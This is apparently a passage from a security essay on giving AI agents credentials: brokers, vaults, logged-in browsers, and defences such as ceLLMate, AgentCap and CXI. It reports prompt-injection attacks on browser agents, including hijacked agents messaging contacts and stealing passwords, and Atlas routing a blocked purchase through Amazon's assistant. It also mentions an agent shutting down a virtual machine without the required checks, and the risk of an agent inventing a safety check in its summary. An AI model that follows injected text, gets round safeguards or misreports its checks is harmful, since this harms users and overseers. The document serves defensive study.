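The second attack is a better test because the malware targeted the gateway's own store of keys. On 21 October, LiteLLM's release system published a malicious version to PyPI and a malicious container image to the container registries. Companies that used the image's most common tags received it automatically. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. Wiz also found that the malware queried the database table where a LiteLLM gateway keeps its provider credentials. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to.

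Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that the malware looked for the saved logins of coding agents, including Codex and Claude. It ran whenever Python started in an affected environment, even if no program there used LiteLLM.

These reports show what the malware was written to take, which is weaker evidence than a count of gateways whose keys were stolen. Still, someone thought a gateway's key store was worth writing code specifically to target, so the concern about concentrating credentials there is well founded.

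An agent's credentials were also central to the break-in. According to LiteLLM's analysis, somebody put the master key to an experimental agent platform in a public repository in May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. To open pull requests on GitHub, the platform's agents had a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. In October the attacker used the master key to take that token, which gave them full access to every repository.

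This is another case of a borrowed login, and this one belonged to the user with the most access in the organisation. Opening pull requests requires very little access, so a token limited to that job would have given the attacker much less.

The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had previously allowed only an account tied to a particular device to approve a release, but it had recently relaxed this rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Requiring two people adds little protection when an attacker can obtain both people's credentials.

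LiteLLM's own system also signed the malicious version, so a user who checked only the signature would have seen nothing wrong. But the build records for the container image named the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real project is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. SLSA's last check compares the recorded source with the expected one and should have caught the difference.

LiteLLM had other faults that bear on the fourth premise. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two, both now fixed. One let a user with read-only access take over the gateway, and the other let any user make it send provider keys to an outside server. In March, LiteLLM also disclosed that some configurations of its content checks had logged request headers with the keys in them. The first premise is about the risk of this kind of leak in a harness, but this one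 occurred in the gateway.

Besides holding keys, LiteLLM translates requests between providers, tracks spending, manages users and runs plug-ins, and each function adds code that can fail. A program that only adds credentials to approved requests has less code to attack. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a small broker with a short list of destinations, but doubtful for a large gateway that also stores keys. Dividing credentials among several brokers would also limit how many are lost in a compromise, as long as the brokers don't all install the same bad release at the same time.

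### A vault on the agent's own machine

Thakker also objects that a vault on the same host as the agent has moved the secret without protecting it. This is clearly right if both run under the same user account on a laptop, because a program launched by the agent could then read the vault's files or request the key from the vault as the agent does.

The objection is weaker where something on that host separates the agent's code from the vault. Docker's proxy runs on the user's own computer but outside the sandbox, so code in the sandbox can't read its memory or files. The sidecar in *Caging the Agents* is in a separate container, and the design puts a further layer between the agent's container and the shared kernel. The vault's security depends on whether an attacker who controls the agent's code has to break through another barrier to reach it. A second machine provides a strong barrier,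 but only if the agent has no administrator's login to it.

Thakker also warns that agents sharing one credential behind a proxy look identical in a service's logs. The proxy can solve this by checking each agent's identity and using a separate credential for each one. If a service offers just one key, only the proxy's log can show which agent made a request.

### When the broker stops working

A broker can also fail without an attacker. LiteLLM reports outages in April 2026 that began when a gateway briefly lost contact with its database. The reconnection code froze the whole program, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. The software managing the gateways treated them as failed and shut them down, which turned a short database fault into a full outage.

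In September, one customer's gateways ran out of memory, and the operating system killed them dozens of times over three days. The cause was a one-line change meant to protect credentials by masking them in the records of failed requests. The masking function copied the records in a way that roughly doubled their size with each retry. The outage also required a failing model provider and an unreachable data store. Running several copies of the gateway did not help because they all had the same fault.

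How much work stops when a broker fails depends on what the broker is for. If a broker for the accounting service fails, Maya's agent can't look up invoices but can still write code and run tests. If the gateway to the model fails, the agent can do nothing. Keeping the model's key and the tool keys in separate brokers prevents a fault in the tool broker from stopping everything.

During an outage, people are also tempted to paste a key into the sandbox to keep working. An operator can prepare for this with an emergency credential that covers one service and expires within an hour, which is safer than whatever key someone finds in a hurry.

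## A logged-in browser as an environment

A browser logged in to a user's accounts is the hardest of the four environments to secure. Agents that write, review or test code can manage with a few narrow credentials, and the review and verification environments need no contact with the outside. A browsing agent has to read pages written by strangers, often on the same site where it acts. Its access usually comes from a session cookie, a piece of data that a website gives the browser after login and the browser sends back with every later request. The cookie normally carries all the user's rights on that site. Hiding it from the agent is worthwhile but achieves less than hiding a key does, because the agent can still do most of what the user can by clicking.

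### One login and one later request

Suppose Maya wants an agent to download November's invoices from a supplier's website, which requires a password and a six-digit code from her phone.

1. The browser loads the login page, and Maya's password manager puts the password in the form. Dots hide it from anyone looking at the screen, but a program that can read the page may be able to read the password too.
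2. The browser sends the password to the site over an encrypted connection. The site checks it and asks for the second factor, another proof of identity.
3. Maya types the code from her phone into the page. The site accepts it, and the code stops working.
4. The site starts a session, a record on its own server that links this browser to Maya's account. It replies with a cookie containing a long random identifier for the session. The browser saves the cookie in its profile, the folder that holds its settings, history and logins.
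5. An hour later, the agent clicks a link to an invoice. The browser adds the cookie to the request automatically, and the site looks up the identifier and sends the invoice.

The cookie is a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use the account without the password or the code until the session ends, which may be weeks later. Some sites require the password again before a sensitive change, such as new bank details, which a copied cookie alone would not satisfy.

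A site can mark a cookie so that scripts in its pages can't read it. The browser still has to read it, and usually attaches it to a request whether Maya, the agent or an instruction in a product review prompted the click. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that apply automatically to whatever a program does, and Hardy's compiler had the same problem.

The agent may also be able to get the second factor. If the codes arrive by email and Maya's mailbox is open in the same browser, the agent can read them. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that researchers from the security firm Zenity logged in to accounts this way through a hijacked Claude browser extension, and presented the work at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. A code that appears only on Maya's phone avoids this problem.

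### Capability, identity and evidence in a browser

A browsing environment's capabilities are the sites it can open, whether it can act on each site or only read it, the forms it can submit, and the files it can download or upload. For Maya's task, the agent needs to open the invoice pages on one site, perhaps submit a form for choosing dates, and download files to one folder.

Browsers are not built to enforce such a list. An agent usually acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is at that spot on the screen. Blocking the tool that opens web addresses does not help much. When the team tried this, the agent reached the forbidden site through a search engine.

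The agent normally acts under Maya's identity, because an ordinary session cookie doesn't identify a second party. If the supplier lets customers add users, Maya's company can give the agent its own account that can only view invoices. Their actions are then separate in the log, and the agent can't change the bank details even if a page contains instructions to do so. But many consumer sites offer only one account, which has full rights.

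The browser can leave several kinds of evidence.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What the page displayed at one moment | That the site carried out the action, or what was outside the window |
| Saved copy of the page's text and structure | What the agent could have read, including text that people can't see | What the agent did next |
| Log of the browser's requests | Which operations the browser requested and how the site replied | Who or what prompted a request, or whether Maya wanted it |
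| The site's own log | Which operations the site carried out in Maya's session | Whether Maya or the agent was using the session |

A screenshot of the words "Payment sent" is weak evidence of payment, because the bank may reject the transfer later. For a download, a request log that includes the file's hash is much better evidence than a screenshot, since it links the file to a specific reply from the site. An investigator who suspects prompt injection needs both the saved pages and the requests, preferably from a recorder the agent can't edit. These records may show that the agent read a planted instruction and then took the action it described, although that sequence doesn't prove the instruction caused the action.

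These records need protection too. A full request log contains the session cookie unless the recorder removes it, so someone who reads the log could take over the session. Screenshots can include private messages and login codes.

### One hostile page and many open accounts

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from reading or changing pages or cookies that belong to another origin (roughly, another website's address). An agent that can see several sites at once can still carry information between them, just as a person can.

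Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with agents in January and February. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, a malicious page got the agent to hand over content from another site. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for a similar theft if a prompt injection succeeded. The separation between sites in these browsers therefore depends on the agent resisting injection. Some agents could also read passwords that were displayed as dots. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made them safer but less useful.

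The theft from Atlas relied on permissive cookie settings and on the second site allowing other pages to embed it, so a careful site could have prevented that version of the attack. Zenity's demonstrations did not depend on a mistake by the site. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes one in which a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Instructions on the newsletter's page led the agent to open the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and message every contact. The messages came from the user's own session, so there was no flaw in WhatsApp to fix.

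In another test, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did. Microsoft had found a similar gap in its own agent.

Zenity found more than 20 problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas the best protected, while SC Media says Chrome did best and that only Google fixed everything Zenity reported. OpenAI has announced that it is retiring Atlas. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible but don't give success rates. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January, so some of the findings concern older versions.

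### Ways to log an agent in

An operator can give an agent access to a website in several ways, which differ in who handles the password and whether the agent can read the session cookie or only use the session.

| Arrangement | Can the agent use the session? | Can the agent read the cookie? |
|---|---|---|
| The user logs in by hand | Yes | Not by clicking and typing, but possibly through scripts, developer tools or the browser's files |
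| A password manager fills in the form | Yes | The same as for a login by hand |
| The browser loads a saved profile | Yes, along with any other sessions in the profile | Yes, if the agent's code can open the profile or export its contents |
| The browser runs on a different machine from the agent | Yes | Only if the remote connection accepts commands for reading cookies |
| The agent uses the service's programming interface (API) | There is no browser session, but the agent can use a token | There is no cookie, and a broker can keep the token from the agent |

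**Login by hand.** Users can pause Chrome's agent and take over at any point, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Maya could therefore type the password and code herself, then let the agent continue. The agent has to stop reading the page while she types. Whether it can read the cookie afterwards depends on its tools. Meng and colleagues assume that a browsing agent cannot open local files or use developer tools, and note that companies can set Chrome policies to enforce such limits. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are particularly cautious about Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts inside web pages. This might also let it read any cookie that a site has not hidden from scripts.

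Chrome asks the user before it signs in to a site through Google Password Manager, and Parker writes that the model has no direct access to stored passwords. This protects the password store, but the password still has to pass through the login form, so the browser should also withhold the page from the model until the login is complete. If a password manager is open in the browser, an attacker can target that account too. Zenity's researchers used Comet to steal all the passwords in a 1Password account and change its master password.

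A saved profile suits a job that runs overnight, because the site treats the browser as already logged in and nobody has to enter a code. Maya's everyday profile would be a poor choice, since it probably includes logins for her mail and bank. A new profile with only the supplier's session limits what a hostile page can reach. The profile contains bearer credentials, so anyone who gets a copy can use them.

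**Remote browser.** Browserbase's *Your AI browser is one malicious &lt;div&gt; away from going rogue* recommends isolating the web session, which protects the user's computer. In one Zenity demonstration, a calendar invitation led Comet to take over a PC because Comet could write to local files. A remote browser would not have had the user's files. Perplexity has since fixed the flaw.

Running the browser on a separate machine does little to protect the accounts that are logged in there. The agent can still send messages or place orders from them, and Meng and colleagues treat the threat as the same whether or not the agent and browser share a machine. The agent may also be able to read the cookie, because programs often control Chrome through its DevTools Protocol, which includes commands for reading cookies. The operator has to block those commands.

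With a programming interface, the agent sends a structured request, such as one for November's invoices, and a broker such as Infisical's *Agent Vault* adds the token. The token can be limited to reading invoices if the service offers such a scope. A program can also check a structured request far more easily than a click. The reply can still contain hostile text, but that text could make the agent do much less.

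An interface for agents is the best choice where it exists, but many websites offer no suitable one. Meng and colleagues think widespread adoption is unlikely soon, and point out that most websites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. Until then, the browser has to limit what an agent can do with an open session.

### How Chrome limits sites

Google published its design for Chrome's agent in December 2025. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and whether each is read-only or read-writable. The agent can read pages from both kinds of origin, but can click and type only on read-writable ones. Chrome withholds content from all other origins from the model, including their advertisements on a permitted page.

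The function receives no untrusted web content, so a hostile page cannot directly cause it to add another site. Information from the permitted sites can go only to the writable ones. A web address can carry private data, so Chrome also limits model-written addresses to known public ones. The first version tracked only the writable set.

In Maya's task, the supplier's site has to be writable because the agent must click on it. The sets would keep the agent away from her bank, but they would not distinguish downloading an invoice from changing the delivery address, or remove a hostile message that another customer had posted on the supplier's pages.

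Chrome leaves those cases to other checks. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of each proposed action but not the web page, and rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. A classifier checks every page for injections. Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent opens sensitive sites on a fixed list. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages, but it may misjudge which actions are consequential. A work log shows the user each step.

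Google has not published success rates for these layers. In Zenity's tests, Chrome's agent never touched the user's local files, and the researchers struggled to get it to open a malicious address. But they did get it to delete servers from an Amazon cloud account, on a site where it presumably had permission to click.

### How ceLLMate limits operations

Meng and colleagues place the check on the browser's requests instead of the agent's clicks. A click has no fixed meaning, but it usually has to cause a request before anything changes on the site. For example, a request to add a login key on GitLab, a code-hosting site, is recognisable however the agent reached the button.

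Suppose a user tells the agent to check out an Amazon shopping cart if the total is under 50 dollars.

1. Amazon's developers have published an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests with named operations such as `ViewCart`, `UpdateCart` and `PlaceOrder`.
2. The developers or another trusted party have written policies for these operations. One allows viewing the cart, and another allows an order up to a maximum amount.
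3. A language model reads the task and the descriptions of the policies, and selects the smallest set that will do. It doesn't read any web pages, so injected text cannot affect its choice.
4. The user reviews the policies and the 50-dollar limit and confirms them. They then stay fixed unless the user changes them.
5. A Chrome extension checks each request against the policies. It blocks the order if the total is too high, and blocks requests to unrelated sites by default.

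To enforce the spending limit, the extension has to read the total from the checkout page and store it, because the request that places the order doesn't include it. If the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, the stored total may be out of date. The prototype slows the agent down to reduce this risk. An agent could also place two orders of 49 dollars each, so the policy may need a counter.

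The team tested how well models choose policies on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each chose exactly the right policies in at least 94 percent of the tasks in every category. On 32 shopping tasks that also required values such as a maximum price, they got everything right 81 to 97 percent of the time. Some errors left out a policy the task needed, which would only stop the agent from finishing. Others granted too much, which the user has to notice in step 4.

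The team then tested enforcement on GitLab, where the permitted tasks were commenting on an issue and upvoting one. The attacks came from WASP, a prompt injection benchmark, but its planted texts were too weak to test a defence. They had succeeded less than 17 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7 percent against the other models tested. So the team wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted the attackers' goals, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, as a completely hijacked agent might. The extension blocked all 12.

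The selected policies allowed none of those goals, so the result mainly confirms that the extension intercepts the requests it is supposed to. That matters because the protection doesn't depend on the model resisting an injection. But a hijacked agent with permission to comment could still put private information in a comment, and the extension does not check WebSocket messages.

The extension added a modest delay of 7 to 15 percent. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. The sitemaps are a bigger obstacle, because every site would need its own and would have to keep it current. The team wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab operations. The extension adds no protection for operations missing from the sitemap.

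Chrome's design requires much less from website owners, which probably makes it easier to deploy widely, but its fixed limits apply to whole sites. ceLLMate can also limit specific operations within a site, where most of the damage to a logged-in account would happen.

### How often injections succeed

The most recent detailed injection success rates for browser agents come from Anthropic. It places an attack where the agent is certain to encounter it, makes ten attempts in each scenario, and uses a program to check whether the injection worked. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, used 129 scenarios, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, used 110. Anthropic ran each model with extended thinking, both without safeguards and in auto mode, which scans incoming content for injections and separately blocks dangerous actions.

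| Share of attempts that succeeded | July, no safeguards | July, auto mode | September, no safeguards | September, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 2.64% | 0% |

The scenarios changed between July and September, so only results from the same month can be compared fairly. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included.

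Newer models have become harder to hijack, although the most capable models are not always the most resistant. Auto mode greatly reduced successful hijacks, even for models that did badly without it. For Opus 4.8, it cut the success rate from nearly one attempt in three to about one in 1,300.

The model a user selects may not be the one that reads the page. Anthropic's safety filters sent about 16 percent of the attack attempts against Fable 5.1 to older models, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The other eight came from roughly 920 attempts that Fable 5.1 handled itself, a rate of about 0.9 percent.

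The zeros are encouraging but don't rule out risk. Even if the 110 scenarios had been a random sample of attacks, which they were not, up to about 2.7 percent of scenarios could still be vulnerable. Anthropic's testers developed the September attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the current model and its safeguards.

In Anthropic's coding tests, an attacker program that had trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 12.8 percent of its attempts on Fable 5.1, even with the scan for injections switched on. Those tests did not include auto mode's second layer, and without the scan every success came through an older model, so the figure doesn't carry over to browsing. It still shows that success rates depend heavily on the attacker. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI conceded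 in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Another defence is to remove hostile text before the model reads it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection is becoming the XSS of the web agent era* (2026) describes Prismata, a UC Berkeley system that uses a page's structure to separate the site's own menus and buttons from content that strangers could have written. It then hides the untrusted parts or makes them read-only. In tests on working copies of websites, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 percent and raised the share of tasks completed during an attack from about one in twenty to nearly one in four.

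Without an attack, task completion fell from 29.9 to 26.6 percent, presumably because the filter sometimes removed something the agent needed. Such a filter also suits some tasks better than others, since an agent buying a kettle can ignore the reviews but one summarising them must read what strangers wrote.

All these rates cover only attacks. An agent can also misread a page that contains no attack and order the wrong item, and the site will accept that request too.

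## Wrong actions taken with valid access

An agent that orders the wrong item has misused its access, even if no secret leaked and every request passed authentication. This differs from theft, in which someone gets a copy of a credential and uses it outside the arrangement its owner set up.

### Why hiding the credential does not help

One way to tell a stolen credential from a wrong action taken with valid access is to ask whether replacing the credential would help. If a thief has copied the key that Maya's company uses for payments, a new key ends the thief's access. But a new key wouldn't stop her agent from paying the wrong supplier because of a forged invoice, since the broker would add the new key to that payment too.

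Misuse can happen without an attacker, as Microsoft's virtual machine shutdown showed. Whether or not an attacker is involved, the service receives a valid credential with the request.

NVIDIA's red team, which tests AI agents by attacking them, kept finding the same four weaknesses: no control over who can use the agent, tools that run arbitrary code, no limits on outbound network traffic, and secrets in plain text. A broker addresses the last, but the other three can lead to misuse however well the secrets are hidden.

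### The broker as a confused deputy

Suppose a broker adds the payment credential to any request sent to the bank's address. A stranger's email tells Maya's agent to pay a certain account, and the agent complies. This meets all four of Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy. The stranger has no right to pay from the company's account, the broker does, the stranger's request reaches the broker through the agent, and the broker makes the payment.

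A broker has less information than Hardy's compiler, which got the file name directly from the customer. The broker gets its requests from the agent and usually never sees the email that prompted them. Narrow handles like Microsoft's limit the wrong actions an agent can take, but an agent with a handle for one branch can still push bad code to that branch. CapSeal's tests do not show how much a broker's checks help, because neither CapSeal nor its baselines recorded any unauthorised use.

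The broker, or a component in front of it, needs more information than the destination and the credential to refuse the stranger's payment. For example, it could check where the account number came from.

### Permitted destinations, other routes and shared accounts

Limits on egress do little to prevent misuse when the damage happens on a site the agent has good reason to contact. Microsoft points out that a thief would often send stolen material to the same services the agent needs, such as GitHub. An agent investigating a fault could read a customer's private log and paste it into a public discussion of the bug. The site would be on the approved list, and the broker would supply a valid credential for the post.

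An agent may also produce a forbidden effect through a tool that nobody thought to restrict. Microsoft's agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident, and may be able to produce the same effect through three different tools. The virtual machine shutdown took a path that the company's approval policy never intercepted. If an operator disables the tool for restarting servers, the agent may still be able to restart one from the shell or by starting a new deployment. A rule in the service that owns the server covers all these routes, because they all go through that service.

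A shared credential makes both problems harder to investigate. A thief's requests may stand out because they come from an unfamiliar address, but a misused agent's requests come from the usual proxy, under an account that every agent may share. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that IBM's Agent Identity can identify the person as the subject and the agent as the actor in an audit record, as a delegation token does. Such a record still doesn't show what prompted an action.

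### AgentCap's seven checks

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) describes a system that decides separately whether to allow each tool call. AgentCap sits between an agent and its MCP tools. Its policy engine makes seven checks and, if all pass, issues a signed capability. A gateway verifies the capability before forwarding the call. The table applies the checks to the paper's sample policy for sending money.

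| Check | What a payment requires |
|---|---|
| Status | AgentCap has not quarantined the agent |
| Catalogue | The policy contains a capability for sending money |
| Source of arguments | The recipient does not come only from untrusted content |
| Purpose | The agent declares that it is paying a bill or sending a payment |
| Trust | The agent's trust score is at least 0.8 |
| Prerequisites | The agent holds a valid capability to read the balance |
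| Combinations | The agent holds no other capability that the policy forbids alongside this one |

The resulting capability lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can delegate it within the same session, but the delegated capability must cover the same action and resource, allow no more calls, expire no later, and permit fewer further delegations.

The check on purpose is weak by itself because the model supplies the purpose. The check on arguments is the main protection against the stranger's payment. The policy's author marks each source as trusted, such as the user's instruction, or untrusted, such as the text of emails, and AgentCap records the values that arrive from each one. AgentCap refuses the payment if the stranger's account number appears only in an email, but allows it if Maya typed the number herself.

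This rule can block legitimate payments. If Maya writes "pay the invoice in my inbox", the account number also appears only in an email, so the rule would block the payment unless her agent had a trusted record of the supplier's account. The rule can also allow a wrong payment. If her instruction names two suppliers and planted text leads the agent to pay the wrong one, the payment passes because the recipient appears in a trusted source. The sample policy covers only the recipient, so planted text could also change the amount.

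The check on combinations partly prevents leaks through permitted destinations. A policy can forbid an agent from holding both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside, and a separate analyser looks for such pairs before anyone deploys the policy. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the analyser examined all 28 pairs and found no such leak. It also found that two conflicting rules made the capability for deleting a customer impossible to obtain. But the rule only covers capabilities that an agent holds at the same time, so an agent could read a secret, let its read access expire, and then ask for permission to send a message with the secret still in its prompt.

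The trust score starts at 0.8. Each denial multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. A single denial lowers the score to 0.56, which is too low for a payment under the sample policy. By these formulas, the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. Three denials in a row put the agent in quarantine. This limits an agent that keeps probing for weaknesses, but an attacker who could plant text that provokes denials might stop the agent from paying anyone.

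### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. They also measured how many tasks agents completed without an attack.

| | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | 45.6% | 33.2% | 23.2% | 12.0% |
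| Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | 5.1% | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | 73.6% | 75.7% | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack with AgentCap | 74.9% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| Drop in completion when there was no attack | 3.1 points | 7.2 points | 11.7 points | 5.9 points |

These figures are better evidence than PORTICO's zeros, because the benchmarks' criteria for a successful attack didn't depend on AgentCap's policy. The team also fixed its policies before the runs, but it wrote them from descriptions of the same user tasks it then tested. A company has to write policies for requests it hasn't seen. Each figure comes from a single run, and both models are well behind the current ones.

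The zeros for GPT-5.4 also depend partly on the model. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy left an argument unprotected or a source unlabelled. Others only needed the model to write a certain reply, which no check on tool calls can prevent. GPT-5.4 ran behind the same kind of checks, so it probably scored zero because these attacks didn't lead it into the gaps. The attacks were the same with and without AgentCap, and an attacker who had studied the policy might find the gaps.

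On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap also did better than Progent, a system in which the model writes a policy for each task. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate arguments that the model had not anticipated, so its agents completed only 59.6 percent of tasks during attacks.

A smaller test supports the distinction between theft and misuse. In a scripted scenario with three malicious calls, a baseline that limited only a token's lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before reaching its limit. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work. Short-lived tokens help against a thief who needs time, but a misused agent can do damage before its token expires.

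AgentCap's design assumes that attackers cannot forge signatures or bypass the gateway, and that the policy's author has labelled the sources correctly. It doesn't yet track where values in an agent's long-term memory came from, so planted text might lose its untrusted label when it passes through memory. The checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

AgentCap may accept a value that an attacker chose, as with Maya's two suppliers. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) describes a system, CXI, that addresses this by tracking what could have influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. CXI treats a field as untrusted if untrusted text could have affected the choice, even when the chosen value is on a trusted list.

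Suppose an agent reads the log from a failed test. The log names the faulty file, but somebody has planted a line in it saying that the change is approved and should go to production twice. CXI requires three kinds of authority before the agent's edit can go ahead.

1. **Fields.** The values that select or authorise the action must come from trusted sources or through a typed release, in which trusted code checks one value from the log and passes it to one named field. The file's path can fill the path field this way. The word "approved" cannot fill the approval field.
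2. **Effect.** A separate program works out exactly what the edit would change in a particular version of the project, and trusted code has to authorise that change. The same edit applied to another version needs new authorization.
3. **Invocation.** The action needs a capability that works once, so the planted line cannot cause a second deployment.

All three must refer to the same manifest *m*, a record that fixes the action, its target, and the state of the project:

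Admit(*m*) ⇒ Fields(*m*) ∧ Effects(*m*) ∧ Invoke(*m*)

If anyone alters the action after the checks, its hash no longer matches and CXI rejects it. The agent may still quote the log in a comment. If another agent later reads the comment, CXI treats the quotation as untrusted again.

Tracking influence is difficult because a model mixes everything in its prompt. With open-weight models, CXI can generate each protected field from a separate prompt that contains only trusted material and released values. With models hosted behind a company's interface, one step extracts facts from the untrusted text, and another fills the protected fields without seeing that text. In Maya's case, the step that chooses the recipient would not see the planted line. This separation makes requests slower. Full requests to hosted models took 9.3 to 15.3 seconds on AgentDojo tasks, partly because each needs several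 exchanges with the model.

### What the CXI tests measured

In the main coding test, Santos-Grueiro recorded no action that ran without the required authority. The 400 runs ended as follows.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The system could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| The proposed effect had no authorization | 61 |
| The action had authorization and ran, but the task failed | 35 |

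The absence of unauthorized actions, like PORTICO's zeros, mainly shows that the gate works as specified. Agents completed 58 percent of the tasks. Without results for the same tasks with no gate, it isn't clear how many of the failures are due to CXI.

The AgentDojo results don't give a success rate comparable to AgentCap's either. Agents safely completed 199 of 720 runs, but that total covers six different defences. CXI admitted 204 actions in its part of the test, all with the required authority.

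The figures on what models propose are more informative because they are measured before the gate can block anything. When open-weight models had to choose between an authorized action and an unauthorized one, they chose the unauthorized one in 196 of 300 cases, and in 67 when the prompt explained the policy. Hosted models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose it in 85 of 400 cases without the explanation and in none with it. Telling a good model the rules may therefore prevent a large share of misuse, but a prompt that worked in 400 prepared cases could still fail against an attacker who can try others.

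Santos-Grueiro also tested partial versions of the design on 20 prepared attacks. A version that tracked only the source of each argument stopped 12. A version with capabilities for individual fields, but no record of which permissions the agent had already used up, stopped 10. CXI stopped all 20. CXI and the source-tracking version both allowed all six legitimate actions. The attacks illustrate different ways to fail, and the results are little evidence of how common each one is. AgentCap also tracks sources but makes six other checks, so the source-tracking version is not a fair substitute for it.

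CXI's guarantee holds only if every route to an effect passes through its gate, including helper programs and scripts that packages run during installation. This is the gap between tools again, and CXI leaves the operator to close it. Someone also has to classify every field. The policies for 24 kinds of action covered 149 fields, and an audit of the early versions found 18 problems, half of them serious.

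An agent can follow correct policies and still do its work wrong. In a review of 40 tasks that had passed every authority check, 11 needed a person's attention, for reasons such as missing tests.

### Operation, target and evidence

Neither system would necessarily have stopped Microsoft's virtual machine shutdown. AgentCap's prerequisite check tests whether the agent holds the capability to run a safety check, but not whether the safety check ran or what it found. CXI can make a precondition part of a permission, but it does not determine whether an authorized action is a good idea.

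Microsoft's design judges each action by its operation, its target and the evidence for it. The command name alone is not enough, because the same command can restart a disposable test machine or a server that other systems depend on. A guard outside the agent's reasoning scores all three before the action runs. Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead, but actions on critical targets, or with missing or doubtful evidence, wait for a person.

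The company is still building this guard and calls it the least settled part of its design. The production system follows a much simpler rule, under which the agent reads freely, a person approves every change, and the system blocks deletions. The examples in the table below are invented.

| Proposed action | Rule in production | Proposed guard |
|---|---|---|
| Read a server's logs | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
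| Restart a test machine that a current check shows has stopped responding | Waits for a person | Goes ahead |
| Restart the same machine when the check could not run | Waits for a person | Waits for a person |
| Shut down a server that customers depend on, with all checks complete | Waits for a person | Waits for a person |
| Delete a database | Blocked | Presumably still blocked |

The simple rule would have stopped the shutdown if it had covered the path the agent took, but it requires many approvals. Microsoft argues that if every meaningful action needs one, the person is still operating the system click by click. Approving only the overall plan would leave the agent's later actions unchecked, because it can change its plan between any two tool calls.

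Microsoft also says the guard already lets an alert start an investigation in which the agent carries out low-risk actions by itself. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that sends every change to a person, unless the guard so far runs only in trials. Microsoft has published no error rates for the guard.

The guard's effectiveness will depend heavily on where it gets its evidence. If it reads the agent's own summary, it could mistake an invented safety check for a real one. In the shutdown, the agent had a memory of a similar case, which could pass for evidence but contained no information about the machine in question. A guard that fetched the check results itself would have found two missing.

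### An AI reviewer in OpenShell

NVIDIA has tested an automatic approver on requests for new access rather than on individual actions. NVIDIA says OpenShell, its open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, denies access by default and enforces policy outside the agent's process. A policy can let an agent read from a service but block it from writing to the same service.

When OpenShell refuses a request, the agent can propose a narrow change to the network rules, which a developer outside the sandbox normally approves or rejects. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, the approval applies to the exact rule, and the agent's reasons are only supporting context. The agent's explanation therefore cannot widen an approved rule, though it may still persuade the developer to approve a bad one.

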